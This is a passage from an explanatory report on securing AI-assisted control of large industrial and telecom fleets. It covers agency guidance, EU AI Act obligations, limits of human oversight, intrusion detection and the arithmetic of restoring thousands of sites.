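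The agencies warn that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because they can invent plausible but false information. The agencies expect language models to be used mainly in business systems, working on data exported from the OT network, and smaller predictive models to run closer to the equipment. Some modern PLCs already run predictive models, for example to detect anomalies.

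The agencies also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment by hand. They suggest training people to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate vibration sensor or their own senses. Nobody can hear a failing pump at an unattended site, so the separate sensor has to be installed beforehand.

The guidance is voluntary and reports no tests of its advice. Security companies that sell products for this market, such as Darktrace, Fortinet and Nozomi Networks, contributed to it. Its advice on fallback is still sound, because a fallback limits the damage whether the cause is an attack, a faulty sensor or a badly trained model.

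### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places binding duties on the makers and users of high-risk AI systems, including record-keeping, human oversight and cybersecurity. High-risk systems include AI used as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

These duties were supposed to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI safety components in certain regulated products, such as lifts. The amendments were in force by the end of July, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

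The amendments also redefine "safety component". AI qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used only for things like convenience or better performance qualifies only if its failure would endanger health and safety. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* points out that considering the consequences of failure can cover systems that at first seem unrelated to safety.

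The European Commission published draft guidelines on the categories in May 2026, before the amendments were final. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) explains that, under the draft, the infrastructure rule applies only if the government has designated the operator as a "critical entity" under a separate directive. The same AI could therefore be high-risk at a national grid company but not at a small private port. The guidelines are not binding, and Secure Privacy (2026) expected the final version by the end of the year.

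According to McCann FitzGerald, the draft counts AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights as high-risk, but not AI that only provides insights about traffic flow. The car counter in the earlier street-cabinet example falls between the two because it requests new timings, but a separate controller with fixed rules carries them out. It is probably closer to the high-risk example, since no person decides whether to change the lights.

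The draft gives AI that forecasts electricity demand while other equipment handles safety as an example that is not high-risk, and a battery controller like Elisa's looks more like that. The argument that the controller is not high-risk is much stronger if each site has its own limits on the battery. Without them, a malfunction could cut off emergency calls during a power cut, and a regulator might say that this endangers people.

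Systems already on the market before the duties apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption also covers new units of the same type and model, so an operator could keep installing an unchanged product at new sites after December 2027. This gives suppliers a reason to avoid major redesigns, including ones that would improve security. It is unclear whether retraining a model would count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities, such as those for a city's traffic lights, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

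### Can people oversee thousands of sites?

The joint guidance gives the example of a fictional AI system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, which leaves an engineer plenty of time to check each prediction. The example fleet, by contrast, makes about 605,000 decisions a day. Spending ten seconds checking each one would take 210 people working eight-hour shifts every day, and most of them would stop paying attention within a few hours.

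Staff could instead review only the decisions that software flags as unusual. If it flagged one in 1,000 and each took two minutes to review, three people could handle the roughly 20 hours of work a day. If it flagged one in 100, the operator would need 25 people. The software would also have to flag the right decisions, and a careful attacker would try to make bad ones look ordinary.

Human oversight can prevent harm only if staff can notice a problem, understand it and act in time. They often have time when the problem involves batteries, because an average Elisa battery takes about nine hours to run down. They would have only 21 minutes to save the chemical process, and no time to check a radio setting that changes every millisecond.

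People therefore can't approve every decision in a large fleet. They can still set the limits, approve new models and order the whole fleet into its safe state. The backup controllers have to handle anything that needs a faster response.

### Detecting an attack at a site nobody visits

Logs need to be stored where intruders can't reach them, as the Polish attacks showed. CISA recommends sending them out of the OT network without opening a route back in. For an AI system, the logs should include the model's inputs and outputs. CISA and ASD's ACSC also want the AI to have its own identity in the logs, so that investigators can tell its actions from those of a person or another machine.

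Each site should also report to the central controller at regular intervals, for example with a signed, numbered message every minute. A missed check-in is weak evidence of an attack because mobile links also fail for ordinary reasons. If every site's link fails once a month on average, the operator will see about 70 failures a day across 2,100 sites.

If link failures were independent, 15 or more would occur in the same hour less than once in 200 years. Storms and power cuts cause such clusters, but usually among sites that are close together. Fifteen sites that go silent at once in different parts of the country and share only their software deserve immediate investigation.

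Having many identical sites also makes attacks easier to detect. If one tower's computer suddenly uses twice as much memory as the other 2,099, or runs a program that none of them has, the operator should find out why. CISA's guide suggests watching for changes like these on small industrial computers, because operators seldom modify them. Comparing sites with each other fails if an attacker changes the whole fleet at once, so the operator should also compare each site with its own approved configuration.

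The guide describes two ways to define suspicious behaviour. *Baseline-based detection* learns what is normal and reports deviations. It works well in OT, where little changes from day to day, but a system that learned only from summer data may raise alarms at the first frost. *Specification-based detection* uses a list of what equipment may do. For example, a tower may contact only the central controller, and nobody may reprogram its PLC without a job ticket. This method suits a fleet of identical sites because engineers can write one set of rules and use it at every site.

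False alarms increase with the number of sites. Suppose a detector raises a false alarm at each site on one day in 1,000. The owner of a single site would get a false alarm about once every three years, while an operator with 2,100 sites would get about 770 a year. With 2.1 real intrusions a year, as in the earlier example, and a detector that catches 90 per cent of them, only about one alarm in 400 would be genuine.

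As with the tamper sensors, the operator could wait for a second, independent signal on the same day. If that signal is present by chance on one day in 100 and accompanies 80 per cent of the detected intrusions, there would be about eight false alarms a year and one alarm in six would be genuine, but the operator would miss 28 per cent of intrusions instead of 10. The two signals must be independent. A door sensor and a vibration sensor are not independent during a storm, because the storm can trigger both.

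### Restoring 2,100 sites

Suppose an attack disables the computer at every site and each one needs a visit. With 30 crews making four visits a day, the operator can restore 120 sites a day:

2,100 ÷ (30 × 4) = 17.5 days

This assumes that the crews work every day and every repair succeeds. The table shows how other assumptions change the result.

| Situation | Visits needed | Days |
|---|---|---|
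| Every site needs one visit | 2,100 | 17.5 |
| One site in ten needs a second visit | 2,310 | 19.3 |
| The operator can restore 80 per cent of sites remotely | 420 | 3.5 |
| Every site needs a new computer, with 100 in stock and 50 arriving a day | 2,100 | 40 |

Spare parts can therefore matter more than crews. To keep all 30 crews busy while only 50 new computers arrived each day, the operator would need 1,225 in stock, which few companies would pay for. If the attack damaged only software, 240 would be enough, because crews could swap 120 computers a day while a depot reinstalled the software on those removed the day before. Reusing computers this way does not work if the attackers may have hidden something in the hardware or firmware that the depot cannot remove.

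CISA suggests keeping some up-to-date equipment ready to swap in. It also advises storing backups of each controller's program and startup values, testing them, and keeping licensed copies of the software needed to load them. Some industrial devices allow only manual backups, so the operator may have to collect these during routine maintenance visits. Without the site's own settings, a pump may not run properly even after a crew installs the right program.

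A *priority list* reduces the harm of the outage, even though restoring every site still takes 17.5 days. If crews visit sites in random order, a site waits 8.75 days on average. Suppose 210 of the sites, such as towers that provide the only coverage for a hospital or a valley, account for half the harm. Restoring those sites first takes less than two days and cuts the total harm by 40 per cent.

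Before restoring any sites, the operator must remove the attackers from the central controller and replace stolen passwords. Otherwise the attackers can disable the first sites again while crews are still restoring the last ones. The attackers in Poland were still in the heat and power plant's network while staff were repairing it. Each restored site should run on its backup controller at first, with the AI switched off until staff have checked the model and its inputs.

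### The risk of remote recovery

Restoring a site remotely depends on recovery hardware, typically a small second computer with its own modem. It can restart the main computer and reload its software even when the main computer no longer starts. A copy of the software should already be on site, in storage that the main computer cannot overwrite, because downloading it could take too long over a slow link.

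Recovery hardware gives an attacker another way in, and whoever controls it can switch off or overwrite every site. CISA calls remote access "a major weakness" in operational technology (OT) but accepts that spread-out infrastructure may need it. A safer design lets the recovery computer only restart the main computer and install signed software from local storage. Each site's recovery computer needs its own keys and a network connection separate from the usual one. The stored software may be out of date, so the site must install the latest security fixes before it rejoins the network.

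A rate limit can reduce the risk with little delay to the overall recovery. At 20 sites an hour, the operator could restore 1,680 sites in 84 hours, the same three and a half days that crews need for the other 420. If a separate service enforced the limit, an attacker who took over the recovery system would also be restricted to 20 sites an hour.

Remote recovery hardware reduces the expected outage only if it adds less than about 3.5 percentage points to the annual chance of a fleet-wide loss. After such a loss, visiting every site causes 18,375 site-days of outage, compared with 3,675 if remote recovery works at 80 per cent of sites. At the 4.4 per cent annual chance of a fleet-wide loss in the earlier example, remote recovery would save about 645 site-days a year on average. However, an attack through the recovery system itself could force crews to visit every site again. A well-restricted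 recovery system should add far less risk than the 3.5-point limit, but one with the same password at every site might not.
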